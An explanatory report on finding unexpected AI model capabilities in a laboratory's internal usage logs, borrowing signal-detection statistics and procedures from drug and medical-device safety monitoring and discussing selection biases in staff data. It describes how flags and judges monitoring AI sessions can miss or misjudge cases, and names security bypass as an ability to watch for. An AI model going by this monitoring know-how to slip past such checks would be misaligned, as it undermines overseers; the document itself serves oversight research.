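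Adding more judges helps less than it would if they were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

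A weaker model may make a more independent second judge. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, compared with about 0.4 among the leading ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. It may be better to give the second judge different evidence, such as the full tool results if the first judge saw only a summary. Either way, the laboratory should measure the second judge's accuracy on sessions the first has flagged.

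The first flag is useful despite its low precision. At five minutes a session, two people could read all of the roughly 1,000 flagged sessions in just over a week and find 16 cases. They would have to read about 160,000 randomly chosen sessions to find that many.

### The cases that random reading misses

Suppose the laboratory instead has people read 4,000 randomly chosen sessions, which would take eight people a week. Each of the 20 file-format sessions has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three.

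Even if a random sample contains no real cases, there could still be many among all the sessions. If a share *p* of all sessions are real cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* random sessions is about e^−*np*. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 4,000 sessions the limit is 0.075%, or about 150 cases a week.

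Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. If the laboratory's readers would recognise only half of the file-format sessions they saw, the limit would double to 300.

A small random sample of sessions is still worth reading because it can reveal kinds of sessions that every flag misses. But it can't replace the flags for finding abilities as rare as file decoding.

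### Estimating how much remains unseen

After some months, the laboratory will want to know whether it has found most of the unexpected abilities that its staff come across. The Good–Turing estimate gives a partial answer. It estimates the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything not yet seen. The estimate is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once.

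Suppose the laboratory has confirmed unexpected abilities in 48 sessions, and they fall into 20 kinds. File decoding appeared in 20 sessions, two other kinds appeared in three each, five appeared in two each, and twelve appeared in one each. The estimated chance that the next such session will show a new kind is 12/48, or about 25%. This is because if one of the 48 sessions were removed at random, there would be a 12/48 chance that its kind didn't appear among the other 47.

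The laboratory might also want to know how many new kinds to expect. Let *n*ₛ be the number of kinds seen exactly *s* times. If it collects *t* times as many sessions again, the expected number of new kinds is

*t*·*n*₁ − *t*²·*n*₂ + *t*³·*n*₃ − …

For another 48 sessions, *t* is 1 and the estimate is 12 − 5 + 2 − 1 = 8. For another 96, *t* is 2 and the formula fails, because the 20 file-format sessions contribute −2²⁰ and bring the estimate to about minus one million.

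Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version that gives little or no weight to the later terms. They repeatedly asked language models to name theorems and diseases, checked the answers against databases, and estimated how many more each model could name. GPT-4o, for example, named 702 distinct theorems out of an estimated 1,189 that it could name. In most of their experiments, the models named only part of what they were estimated to know.

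The method suits repeated questions to one model better than staff sessions, because it assumes independent draws. The 20 file-format sessions are not independent, so counting each ability once per project would help. The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide abilities into kinds, and it covers only abilities that the flags can detect in tasks that staff try.

Unchecked flags would greatly inflate the estimate. False alarms tend to differ from one another, so each one looks like a new kind seen once. If 6 of the 12 kinds seen once were mistakes, removing them would lower the estimate from 25% (12/48) to about 14% (6/42).

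## What drug and medical device monitoring offers

Drug regulators have searched large records for rare, unexpected events since the 1960s. They began after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. They now have a procedure for handling suspected problems, simple statistics for comparing products, and some idea of how often those statistics are misleading. An AI developer can borrow much of this, although regulators look mainly for harm and can take months to reach a decision.

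### Why regulators watch medicines after approval

A company typically tests a new medicine on no more than a few thousand people before approval. If none of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, the rule of three puts the upper limit for its true rate at 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the medicine, as many as 2,000 could have the reaction. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail old people and patients who take several other drugs, and most end too soon to reveal harms that develop over years.

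Regulators collect spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient describes a harm they suspect a medicine caused. The person reporting doesn't need proof. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of these reports. At the end of 2025 it held over 31 million reports on nearly 18 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

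### From a suspicion to a decision

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, and that is convincing enough to justify checking. The guideline then divides the work into stages, which a laboratory could adapt:

| Stage | What regulators do | What the laboratory could do with the file-format sessions |
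|---|---|---|
| Detection | Screen reports, studies and journals for possible links | Flag the sessions |
| Validation | Check that the evidence justifies more analysis | Read a few sessions and check that no test covers the skill |
| Confirmation | Decide within 30 days whether EMA's safety committee should discuss it | Have a second person decide whether it is worth testers' time |
| Analysis and prioritisation | Decide how urgent it is | Move potentially dangerous abilities to the front of the queue |
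| Assessment | Weigh all the available data | Test the model on new formats |
| Recommendation | Change the leaflet, ask for a study or take no action for now | Add a formal evaluation, restrict the model or close the case |

A "confirmed signal" in this procedure means only that the committee should look at the matter. EMA stresses that it doesn't imply the medicine caused the event, so a confirmed signal is much weaker than a confirmed finding about a model.

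During validation, assessors remove duplicate reports and check whether the event is already in the product's leaflet. They also ask whether the event began after the patient took the medicine, whether it went away when the patient stopped taking it, and whether the patient's illness could explain it. The order of events matters in a transcript too. The session is far better evidence of the capability if the model worked out the file's structure before the engineer pasted in part of the specification, rather than after.

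If the assessors can't establish a causal link, they call the signal refuted, but only "at that point in time". EMA expects organisations to record the dates, analyses and reasons for each decision so that others can trace them later. A laboratory has even more reason to keep these records, because if it closes the file-format case on the grounds that half the tables were wrong, the next model may get them right.

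EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. Regulators give reports of these events special attention regardless of the statistics. A laboratory could keep a similar list of abilities, such as bypassing the laboratory's own security, and start an investigation if one appeared in even a single session.

In 2025, EMA's staff closed 74% of the potential signals they reviewed (894 of 1,201) without validating them. They sent only 33 to the committee that year and were still reviewing or monitoring the rest. The committee assessed 60 signals in total, including those from national regulators. Of these, 26 led to changes in product information, such as a mention of eyelash growth for the cancer drug afatinib, and 12 needed only routine monitoring. The committee was still assessing nearly all the others at the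 end of the year.

Adding more searchers may not help much. From February 2018, a pilot scheme required companies to search EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances. By December 2025, they had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies could also report signals through other procedures, so they may have found more. Still, the yield was very low for nearly eight years of searching, and the EU has ended the scheme.

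### The proportional reporting ratio

Some reactions are common among patients whatever they take, so regulators need to know whether a medicine has more reports of a reaction than they would expect. They start by sorting all the reports into four groups:

| | Event of interest | All other events |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | *a* | *b* |
| All other products | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is the event's share of the product's reports divided by its share of the reports for all other products:

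PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)].

A PRR of 1 means the event is as common in the product's reports as in reports for other products. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) suggested three minimum criteria for a signal: at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what would be expected by chance, and chance alone would produce a value of about 4 or higher roughly 1 time in 20.

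Evans and colleagues applied these criteria to UK reports from 1996 to 1998 on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, which shows that the method can find real ones. Another 13% probably came from the disease the drug was meant to treat. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

To apply the PRR to the invented laboratory, suppose that its staff use several models. In one week they run 10,000 sessions with a new model and 190,000 with the others:

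| | File-decoding successes | All other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 12 | 9,988 |
| Other models | 8 | 189,992 |

The ratio is (12/10,000)/(8/190,000) = 28.5. Chi-squared is about 127, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 12 to 70. The result easily meets all three criteria.

These calculations treat the 20 sessions as independent, but four people ran them all. If each session independently had a 5% chance of using the new model, the odds against 12 or more of the 20 doing so would be about 50 billion to one. But one engineer with a folder of similar files may have run all 12, in which case only one of the four people needed to have the new model. If 5% of staff have it, the chance that at least one of any four people does is about 19%, so the evidence would be unremarkable.

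The expected count is also only one, because the new model would account for 5% of the 20 successes if it were no better than the others. With numbers this small, a few sessions can change the ratio a lot. If the other models had succeeded 4 times instead of 8, the ratio would be 57. Even 3 successes with the new model would have met all the criteria, and one engineer could run 3 sessions in a morning.

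Drug regulators face a similar problem when several people report the same case. The EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicate reports in 2025. The laboratory should count the people or projects behind a signal as well as the sessions, even though the sessions are not duplicates.

### Ratios from small numbers

Bayesian methods deal with small counts by starting from the assumption that nothing unusual is happening, so that the ratio is close to 1. A few reports move the estimate only slightly away from 1, while hundreds move it nearly all the way to the observed ratio. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected counts:

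| Observed | Expected | Simple ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 12 | 11.9 |

The second row is the file-format example. Its simple ratio is 12 rather than 28.5 because the expected count is based on all sessions, including those with the new model.

Shrinkage prevents a single odd report from going to the top of the list. However, according to *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine*, it requires more computation and may delay spotting a signal. It also does not correct for dependence between reports, since the formula gives the same result for 12 sessions by one engineer as for 12 sessions by 12 engineers.

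According to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), different statistics can perform about equally well if users choose suitable thresholds. To reduce false alarms, it advises requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a drug that really causes a reaction may raise its risk only modestly. The laboratory might therefore do well to require successes from at least three people and accept any ratio whose lower confidence limit is above 1.

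### How well the screening works

The best evidence comes from a study that compared a statistical screen of EudraVigilance with what regulators did at the time. Researchers worked out when the screen would have flagged each reaction reported between September 2003 and March 2007. The screen required at least three reports and a lower confidence limit above 1 for the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), according to EMA's study register. Macdonald's *EVPM speeds adverse event detection in some cases, study* (2010) reports that the screen would have been earlier than the existing methods for 53.6% of the reactions and later for about 20%, so it is valuable, but relying on it alone would have delayed some discoveries.

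The performance of disproportionality analysis varies a lot between databases. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* discusses a comparison of several methods on databases held by companies, national agencies and international organisations. No method was consistently best, and methods that found more real adverse reactions often produced more false alarms. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore advises organisations to test a screening system on the database they will use it with.

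A laboratory can test the ratio on abilities it already knows about. It could list 50 skills that formal evaluations show the new model gained, then check how many of them the ratio flags in staff sessions, and how soon. By contrast, drug researchers lack a gold-standard set of known reactions to test their methods on, as Coste (2022) noted in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a review of 25 studies of how well such methods find signals in routine health data.

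### Missing reports, publicity and masking

People report only a small share of the harms they see. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. If the laboratory relied on voluntary reports and its staff reported at the same rate, it would hear about roughly one of the 20 file-format sessions. Its logs have a major advantage because they record sessions whether or not anyone thinks they are worth mentioning. But a flag can still miss most of the real cases, and the counts would then be too low, as they are with voluntary reports.

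Under-reporting can distort the PRR when it differs between products or events, and it often does because publicity can change what people report. In New Zealand, regulators received 14 reports about a thyroid hormone tablet in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but not its active one in 2007, and the press covered patients' complaints, regulators received more than 1,400 reports in 18 months, as Faasse, Cundy and Petrie describe in *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009).

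Publicity also affects logs by changing what people try. General praise for a new model may lead staff to use it more for everything, which may hardly move the ratio. But if an engineer posts on Slack that the model can decode strange files, colleagues will try it on their own, and the ratio will rise even though the model hasn't changed. The laboratory should therefore check when the news spread and treat sessions before that date as better evidence.

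Masking works in the opposite direction. When one product accounts for a large share of the reports of an event, it raises the comparison rate and can hide a real problem with another product. Suppose staff used a specialised model in 20,000 of the laboratory's 190,000 other sessions, and it decoded 200 files in addition to the 8 successes already counted. The new model's ratio would fall from 28.5 to 1.1. Excluding the specialised model from the comparison would raise it to about 25. Regulators had to consider masking on a much larger scale when they received very large numbers of reports about COVID-19 vaccines, and a joint group from EMA and national agencies has studied the effect.

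### Rates from health records

Spontaneous reports also don't show how many people took the medicine without incident. In a drug database, *a* + *b* is the number of reports about the medicine, not the number of patients. *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility*, which still uses the thresholds from 2001 alongside others, therefore warns against reading such ratios as estimates of how common a reaction is.

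Active surveillance uses the health records of everyone who took a medicine, including those who had no problems. *Bridging Differences in Outcomes of Pharmacoepidemiological Studies* describes Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) national system for doing this, which uses existing healthcare data in partnership with the organisations that hold it. Insurers and health systems generally keep the patient records, run the FDA's analysis themselves and return summary results. A laboratory with confidential projects could similarly run one program on each team's transcripts and collect only the counts.

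The case of dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how much a denominator can change the conclusion. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had less reason to report it. In 2012, the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common with warfarin.

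That comparison didn't adjust for differences between the patients. In 2014, the FDA announced the results of a study that did, covering more than 134,000 older patients. It found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, but 28% more major gastrointestinal bleeding.

Internal logs have a denominator, because the laboratory knows how many sessions its staff ran with each model. A ratio of 28.5 therefore compares successes per session. To compare the models' ability, the laboratory needs to know how often staff *tried* to decode a file. If they tried 15 times with the new model and 10 times with the others, then 12 and 8 successes both give a success rate of 80%.

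### Searching many outcomes at once

Sentinel's ordinary comparisons require someone to choose an outcome first, such as bleeding. Tree-based scan statistics avoid this by arranging thousands of diagnoses in a tree, from broad branches such as heart disease down to specific conditions, and looking for more cases than expected at every level. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) includes them among the 15 methods it reviews.

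A laboratory could use a tree of tasks. "Data processing" might contain "reading files", which might contain "undocumented binary formats". For each branch, the program compares the observed number of successes with the new model, *o*, with the expected number, *e*. If *o* is larger than *e*, a common version of the score is

*o* · ln(*o*/*e*) − (*o* − *e*).

File decoding, with 12 successes observed and 1 expected, scores 18.8. Data processing as a whole might have 1,020 successes against 1,000 expected, which scores only 0.2. The tree also helps when a capability is spread over several narrow tasks. Three related tasks with 5 successes each, against 2 expected for each, would score 1.6 individually but 4.7 as a branch.

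With thousands of branches, some will score highly by luck. To allow for this, the program shuffles the data 999 times, for example by reassigning the new model to sessions at random, and each time records the highest score anywhere in the tree. If the real data's highest score is higher than all 999, the probability of getting such a result by luck is about 1 in 1,000, however many branches there are.

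The laboratory should shuffle the model assignments among people rather than sessions, because one person's sessions tend to be alike. If one engineer ran all 12 file-format sessions with the new model, about 5% of the shuffles would assign that engineer the new model and credit it with the same 12 successes. The result would be borderline at best.

The method can work even if nobody suspects file decoding, but the tree needs a branch where file decoding would stand out. The fixed categories that OpenAI and others have used are too broad. The laboratory could build a finer tree by grouping similar sessions automatically, as Clio does. It should group them only by the users' requests, because groups that also depended on the models' replies might only reflect differences in the models' writing styles.

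### A cancer linked to breast implants

Medical devices are in some ways more like AI models than drugs are, because manufacturers often change them and small differences between versions can matter. In January 2011, the FDA announced a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. It knew of only about 60 cases worldwide, among an estimated 5 to 10 million women with implants. But the cancer occurs in the breast tissue of about 3 in 100 million American women without implants, so even a few dozen cases were suspicious.

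Finding out which implants were responsible took much longer. By February 2017, the FDA had received 359 reports, but only 231 included the implant's surface type. Of those, 203 involved textured implants and 28 involved smooth ones. In July 2019, with 573 known cases and 33 deaths, the agency asked Allergan to recall its BIOCELL implants. It estimated that their risk was about six times that of other manufacturers' textured implants sold in the US.

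If earlier models had been practically unable to decode files, a few well-documented successes would likewise be strong evidence that something had changed. To find out what had changed, the laboratory would need a record of the exact model version, tools and settings used in each session.

### Looking for benefits

EMA's general definition of a signal covers beneficial events as well as harmful ones, but its monitoring of the EudraVigilance database counts only adverse reactions. Doctors and patients also have little reason to report benefits to a regulator. As a result, researchers have usually learned of unexpected benefits in other ways.

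Sildenafil is the best-known example. In the early 1990s, Pfizer was testing it as a treatment for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, when some men in an early trial reported erections. The company then ran trials for erectile dysfunction, and the FDA approved the drug as Viagra in 1998. Researchers were already recording side effects, but someone had to recognise that this one could be useful. A laboratory's search could fail at this step if its reviewers dismissed an unexpected success as irrelevant to the engineer's task.

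Some researchers have since searched for benefits deliberately. Zhao, Nishimura and colleagues (2013) used the FDA's reports to look for drugs that might reduce the risk of heart attack associated with rosiglitazone, a diabetes medicine. Patients who also took exenatide, another diabetes medicine, had fewer reports of heart attacks than expected, and experiments in mice suggested a mechanism. However, an unusually low count has many possible explanations. For example, doctors may prescribe the combination to patients with healthier hearts.

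Patients' own words may be a better source. Ru, Li and colleagues (2019) labelled 15,714 sentences from a filtered set of drug reviews on the health website WebMD, and found 447 that described a benefit outside the drug's listed uses. However, these reviewers chose to write about their experience, which the four engineers did not do.

The same ability in an AI model can also be both useful and harmful. Decoding unknown formats helps a company recover old data but could help an attacker find weaknesses in software. A system that flagged only dangerous behaviour might miss the file-format sessions because the engineers' purpose was harmless.

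### Months for drugs, weeks for models

A medicine usually stays the same for decades, so evidence about it keeps accumulating. EMA's standard timetable allows up to 30 days to confirm a signal, two months for the company to submit more data and another two months for the committee to assess it. An AI developer that took five months might finish its report after it had replaced the model, so it would need to complete the same stages in days.

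Log monitoring can move faster than drug monitoring, because a wrong guess at the first stages does little harm and testing is easy. Regulators can seldom ask a patient to take a suspect medicine again to see if the reaction returns, but a tester can give a model the same file fifty times in an afternoon. The work may still be useful if the model is replaced, since its successor can probably decode files too.

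The shortage of early data is harder to fix. If a new model decodes a file in one of every 10,000 sessions and staff run 10,000 sessions a week, the laboratory will wait three weeks on average for the three cases that Evans and colleagues require. The laboratory could lower the minimum to one case for a new model's first month and accept more false alarms. EMA similarly suggests that it may be efficient to use different thresholds for drugs of different ages, because screening becomes less precise the longer a medicine has been on the market.

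## How the choice of users and tasks distorts the record

A laboratory's usage logs don't show what would have happened in sessions its staff never started. Staff choose which tasks to give the model, and some use it far more than others, so the logs over-represent certain people and kinds of work. Collecting more transcripts doesn't fix this. In a May report on AI use, METR (2026) described evidence from broad deployment as plentiful and relatively cheap but "often hard to reason about", because it typically suffers from selection effects.

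### Tasks that people keep for themselves

People mostly give AI the tasks they expect it to complete. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, and the model could do 50 of them. The team gives the model 40 tasks and it completes 32, a success rate of 80%. The model could also have done 18 of the 60 tasks that people did by hand. The record overstates the model's success rate on all the team's work, which would be 50%, and leaves out those 18 tasks. They are a likely place to find unexpected abilities, because the team doubted the model could do them.

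This bias doesn't weaken the evidence from a single verified success, because it affects which sessions exist but not whether a decoded table is correct. METR makes this point in its February note on its own staff's transcripts: "Impressive one-off demonstrations still provide genuine evidence of capability." Success rates are less reliable. The 80% applies only to the kind of task that people handed over, and the rate for the other 60 tasks would be 30%. If nobody tried a task, the lack of successes isn't evidence that the model can or can't do it.

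### How selection undermined METR's experiment

Selection can also distort a randomised experiment if people choose what goes into it. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

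In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

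The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Because the missing people and tasks were those AI would have helped most, METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. In July, METR (2026) still considered the effect very difficult to estimate accurately by experiment.

Developers kept tasks out of METR's experiment when they expected AI to help most with them. The same preference for using AI on such tasks distorts an internal log in the opposite direction. These tasks fill a company's transcripts, and the tasks that people still prefer to do themselves are missing.

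### Skilled staff with plenty of computing power

Employees of an AI company are better placed than almost anyone to get good results from a model. Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI an "unusually favorable environment" for agents. Its workers know the models well, can use them without limits, and share tips and reusable instructions. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of them ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two-thirds of the company's outside Codex users never ran two at once.

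Staff success rates therefore probably overstate what an ordinary customer would get from the same model. This matters less for finding capabilities, because a capability needs to appear only under some realistic conditions, and skilled users with generous budgets are more likely to bring it out. But they are also more likely to supply a decisive hint, and a reader may credit the model with the engineer's contribution.

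The advantage also depends on the subject. A machine-learning engineer knows what to ask next to fix a failing training run, but might accept a vague answer about contract law when a lawyer would have pressed for more detail. In fields where the staff have little expertise, their sessions may understate what the model can do.

### Little law, biology or persuasion

Staff at an AI company mostly do coding and AI research, so they may rarely use the model for work in other fields. Suppose 200 of the invented laboratory's 200,000 weekly sessions involve law. If the model shows a surprising legal skill in one of every 1,000 such sessions, the laboratory will see it about once every five weeks. If a careful reader finds no example in a week, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%, for the skill's true rate in legal sessions. Dividing by all 200,000 sessions would give a limit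 of 0.0015%, which looks far more reassuring but is almost useless for judging the model's legal skill.

A developer that employs lawyers may still learn little about a model's legal abilities until they start using it. According to Johnston and colleagues, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. In departments like these, Codex produced about 20% of AI output by early April and roughly 75% within another month. To someone reading the logs, the model could have seemed to gain legal and recruiting abilities suddenly that spring, even if it had not changed.

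Persuasion may be even harder to observe. An agent might draft a sales email, but its transcript will usually end before the customer reads it. Staff have no ordinary reason to ask for help with most of the biology that worries safety researchers, so finding no sign of these abilities in the logs is very weak evidence that a model lacks them.

### Extra work and heavy users

People did some of the work in the transcripts only because AI made it easy. In an Anthropic survey that METR cites, staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with. OpenAI found that more than a quarter of the work its staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding.

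Extra work, meaning tasks people would not have done without AI, inflates estimates of time saved. It may also raise success rates, because people are probably less strict about a small convenience tool than about code their customers depend on. But it is mostly useful to a laboratory looking for new capabilities, because someone who would never have spent two days on an old binary file may spend two minutes asking an agent to try.

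A small share of staff can supply most of the record. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours a day, while employees at the 99th percentile got about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents in parallel. OpenAI says that in mid-August its researchers at the 90th percentile accounted for more than $7,000 of agent use a day, compared with just over $600 for the median researcher. If 300 of the invented laboratory's 3,000 staff each ran twelve times as many sessions as each of the other 2,700, they would supply 57% of the transcripts.

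The overall success rate would then mostly reflect those 300 people's results. It would probably overstate their colleagues' success, because people tend to use a tool heavily when it works for them. Heavy users may find new abilities sooner, but only in the projects they work on.

### Giving up after a failure

People who fail once may not try again, while people who succeed return with similar tasks. Suppose 100 engineers each have a supply of unknown files. The model can decode 70% of the files held by half of the engineers and 10% of those held by the other half. Everyone tries one file. The 60 who fail stop, and the 40 who succeed each try four more. On average, the record will contain 140 successes in 260 attempts, or 54%, although the model's average success rate across the 100 engineers is 40%.

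Giving up raises the rate here because the people with easy files contribute most of the later attempts. If everyone's files were equally hard, giving up wouldn't change the expected rate. It also distorts the record later, when a better model arrives. The 60 people who gave up have no reason to think the new model will do any better, so they don't try it, and their lack of attempts looks like a continuing limitation.

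A failure in the logs may not mean that the model lacked the ability. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-4. They used a Claude model to label 168,563 of the English conversations, and it labelled 29,640 as failing to meet the user's goal. In 78% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

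To find out why conversations fail, Potts and Sudhof drew a sample of 1,044 of the failures, with at least 100 of each of the eight kinds of hidden failure they had identified. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than GPT-4, answer two separate questions about each conversation. Did GPT-4 lack the knowledge or skill for the task? And did the failure arise from how it behaved in the exchange, for example by guessing what the user meant? The judge gave usable answers for 1,038 conversations:

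| Main cause of the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Interaction | 58% |
| Both interaction and a missing ability | 33% |
| A missing ability | 7% |
| Unclear | The remainder |

The interaction therefore played a substantial part in 91% of the failures. The most common problem, found in 79%, was that the model answered when it should have asked for clarification. An engineer whose request to decode a file failed this way might get a correct table by adding one sentence.

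The 91% figure is easy to overinterpret. A missing ability also played a substantial part in 40% of the failures, and failing to ask an obvious question is arguably a weakness of the model too. By design, the sample over-represents rarer kinds of failure, and a single model judged the causes. The conversations are also old, and most conversations in the wider dataset contain only one user message, so the percentages may not apply to today's agents. But the study is good evidence that a laboratory shouldn't record "the model can't do this" every time a session fails. Where users openly showed that something had gone wrong, the judge named a missing ability as the main cause in 20% of cases, so even a complaint is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

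### When the mix of tasks changes

Selection distorts trends the most, because people change what they delegate as they learn what works. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of one type of task and 10% of another. If the easier type grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks staff delegate, the overall success rate rises from 22% to 46%, even though the model hasn't improved.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Overall success |
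|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 140 of 200 succeed | 80 of 800 succeed | 22% |
| Later month | 420 of 600 succeed | 40 of 400 succeed | 46% |

The success rate more than doubles, although the model hasn't changed. These invented figures show what could happen and don't explain any company's reported trend. They happen to resemble the rise that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours, along with a warning about changes in delegation. OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated length, which removes one source of change, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model.

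A changing mix of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose the next model succeeds at 80% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones. Staff respond by giving it more of the harder tasks, so the easier ones fall from 60% of the total back to 20%. Overall success drops from 46% to 32%, even though the new model is better at both types.

### Fixed task mixes and one vote per user

Holding the mix of tasks fixed corrects the distortion in the second example. The laboratory measures success separately for each type of task, then combines the results using the same weights every month. With the easier type fixed at 60% of the mix, the new model scores 56%, up from 46%. This takes little work once a classifier has labelled the sessions, but it works only if tasks within a type stay similar. It also can't be used to estimate the success rate for a type of task that nobody tried.

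Tasks can be weighted by something other than the number of sessions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that the company's index weights tasks by human working time, which should stop thousands of trivial sessions from dominating the result. The mix can still change unless the weights stay the same.

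Analysts can also reweight data to try to make up for missing people and tasks, but the result then depends heavily on their assumptions. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweighted METR's data, and the estimated speed-up rose from 6% to 20%. The author chose values that favoured a large speed-up to see how much selection might matter, and didn't offer 20% as a best guess.

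Weighting each user equally prevents heavy users from dominating and gives a better picture of the typical user, but it can obscure where most of the work happens. In Johnston and colleagues' data from organisations outside OpenAI, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their AI output with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the engineers' combined output. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

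Giving each user equal weight can overcorrect success rates. In the example of the 100 engineers, averaging each person's success rate gives 28%, because the 60 who gave up after one failure all count as 0%. Counting only each person's first attempt gives the correct 40%. The laboratory should therefore report first attempts separately, although a user's first attempt may also have their worst prompt.

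### Getting people to try other tasks

Reweighting cannot show what the model would have done with a task nobody gave it. The most direct remedy is to draw tasks at random from work people did by hand and have the model attempt them. If the model can do 30% of such tasks, as in the first example, a sample of 200 would produce about 60 successes, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Staff would probably object less than METR's developers did, since nobody has to give up AI. But they may put little effort into tasks they expect the model to fail, so people who are good at prompting should run the sample. A sample of this size would also be much too small to catch anything as rare as the file-format sessions.

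METR is considering other designs for its own experiments. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, or run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more, so that fewer people drop out. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part.

Paying staff to try unfamiliar fields would fill some of the gaps in law and other neglected subjects, but an engineer who asks for an analysis of a lease can't tell whether the answer is right. The laboratory would do better to hire a few lawyers, who could judge the answers and know which questions are hard. It should pay them for their time rather than for surprising results, because paying for surprises would encourage them to exaggerate. Potentially dangerous abilities, such as some in biology, need controlled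 tests by specialists rather than casual experiments by employees.

Outside users do a much wider range of work than staff, but their records are also biased. Online posts are an especially uneven sample. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which drew on 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, warns that people may be more likely to report unusual or frustrating episodes than routine ones. A company's own customer logs avoid that problem, but customers usually get the model later, use it with tighter limits and write less practised prompts. If staff succeed at a task 60% of the time and customers 20% of the time with the same model, the gap may reflect skill, computing power or the files they had. The laboratory could investigate the cause by having experienced staff rerun a sample of the failed customer requests, where its privacy rules allow this.

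## Confirming a surprising observation

To confirm the apparent skill in the file-format sessions, the laboratory has to reproduce it repeatedly on new tasks and rule out ordinary explanations. Most flagged sessions will be false alarms, so the easy checks should come early. The laboratory should save the evidence before doing anything else, because some of it can disappear within days.

### Saving the session and writing down the claim

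The laboratory first preserves the session's full record and the model version that produced it. It also needs a copy of its code from before the session. If the shared code now includes the decoder that the model wrote, an agent repeating the task may find it there and copy it.

Somebody then writes down a specific claim before reading the other 19 sessions. For example, the claim could be that, given ordinary command-line tools and a file in a format it has never seen, the model can work out the position, type and byte order of every field. "The model is good with unusual files" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

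### Checking the result outside the transcript

The session ends with a table and a report of success. A reviewer runs the decoder and compares the table with something the model never saw, such as the readings an instrument displayed when it wrote the file. Having a program turn the table back into bytes and compare them with the original file would catch lost data, but a decoder that read every pair of small numbers as one large number would also pass.

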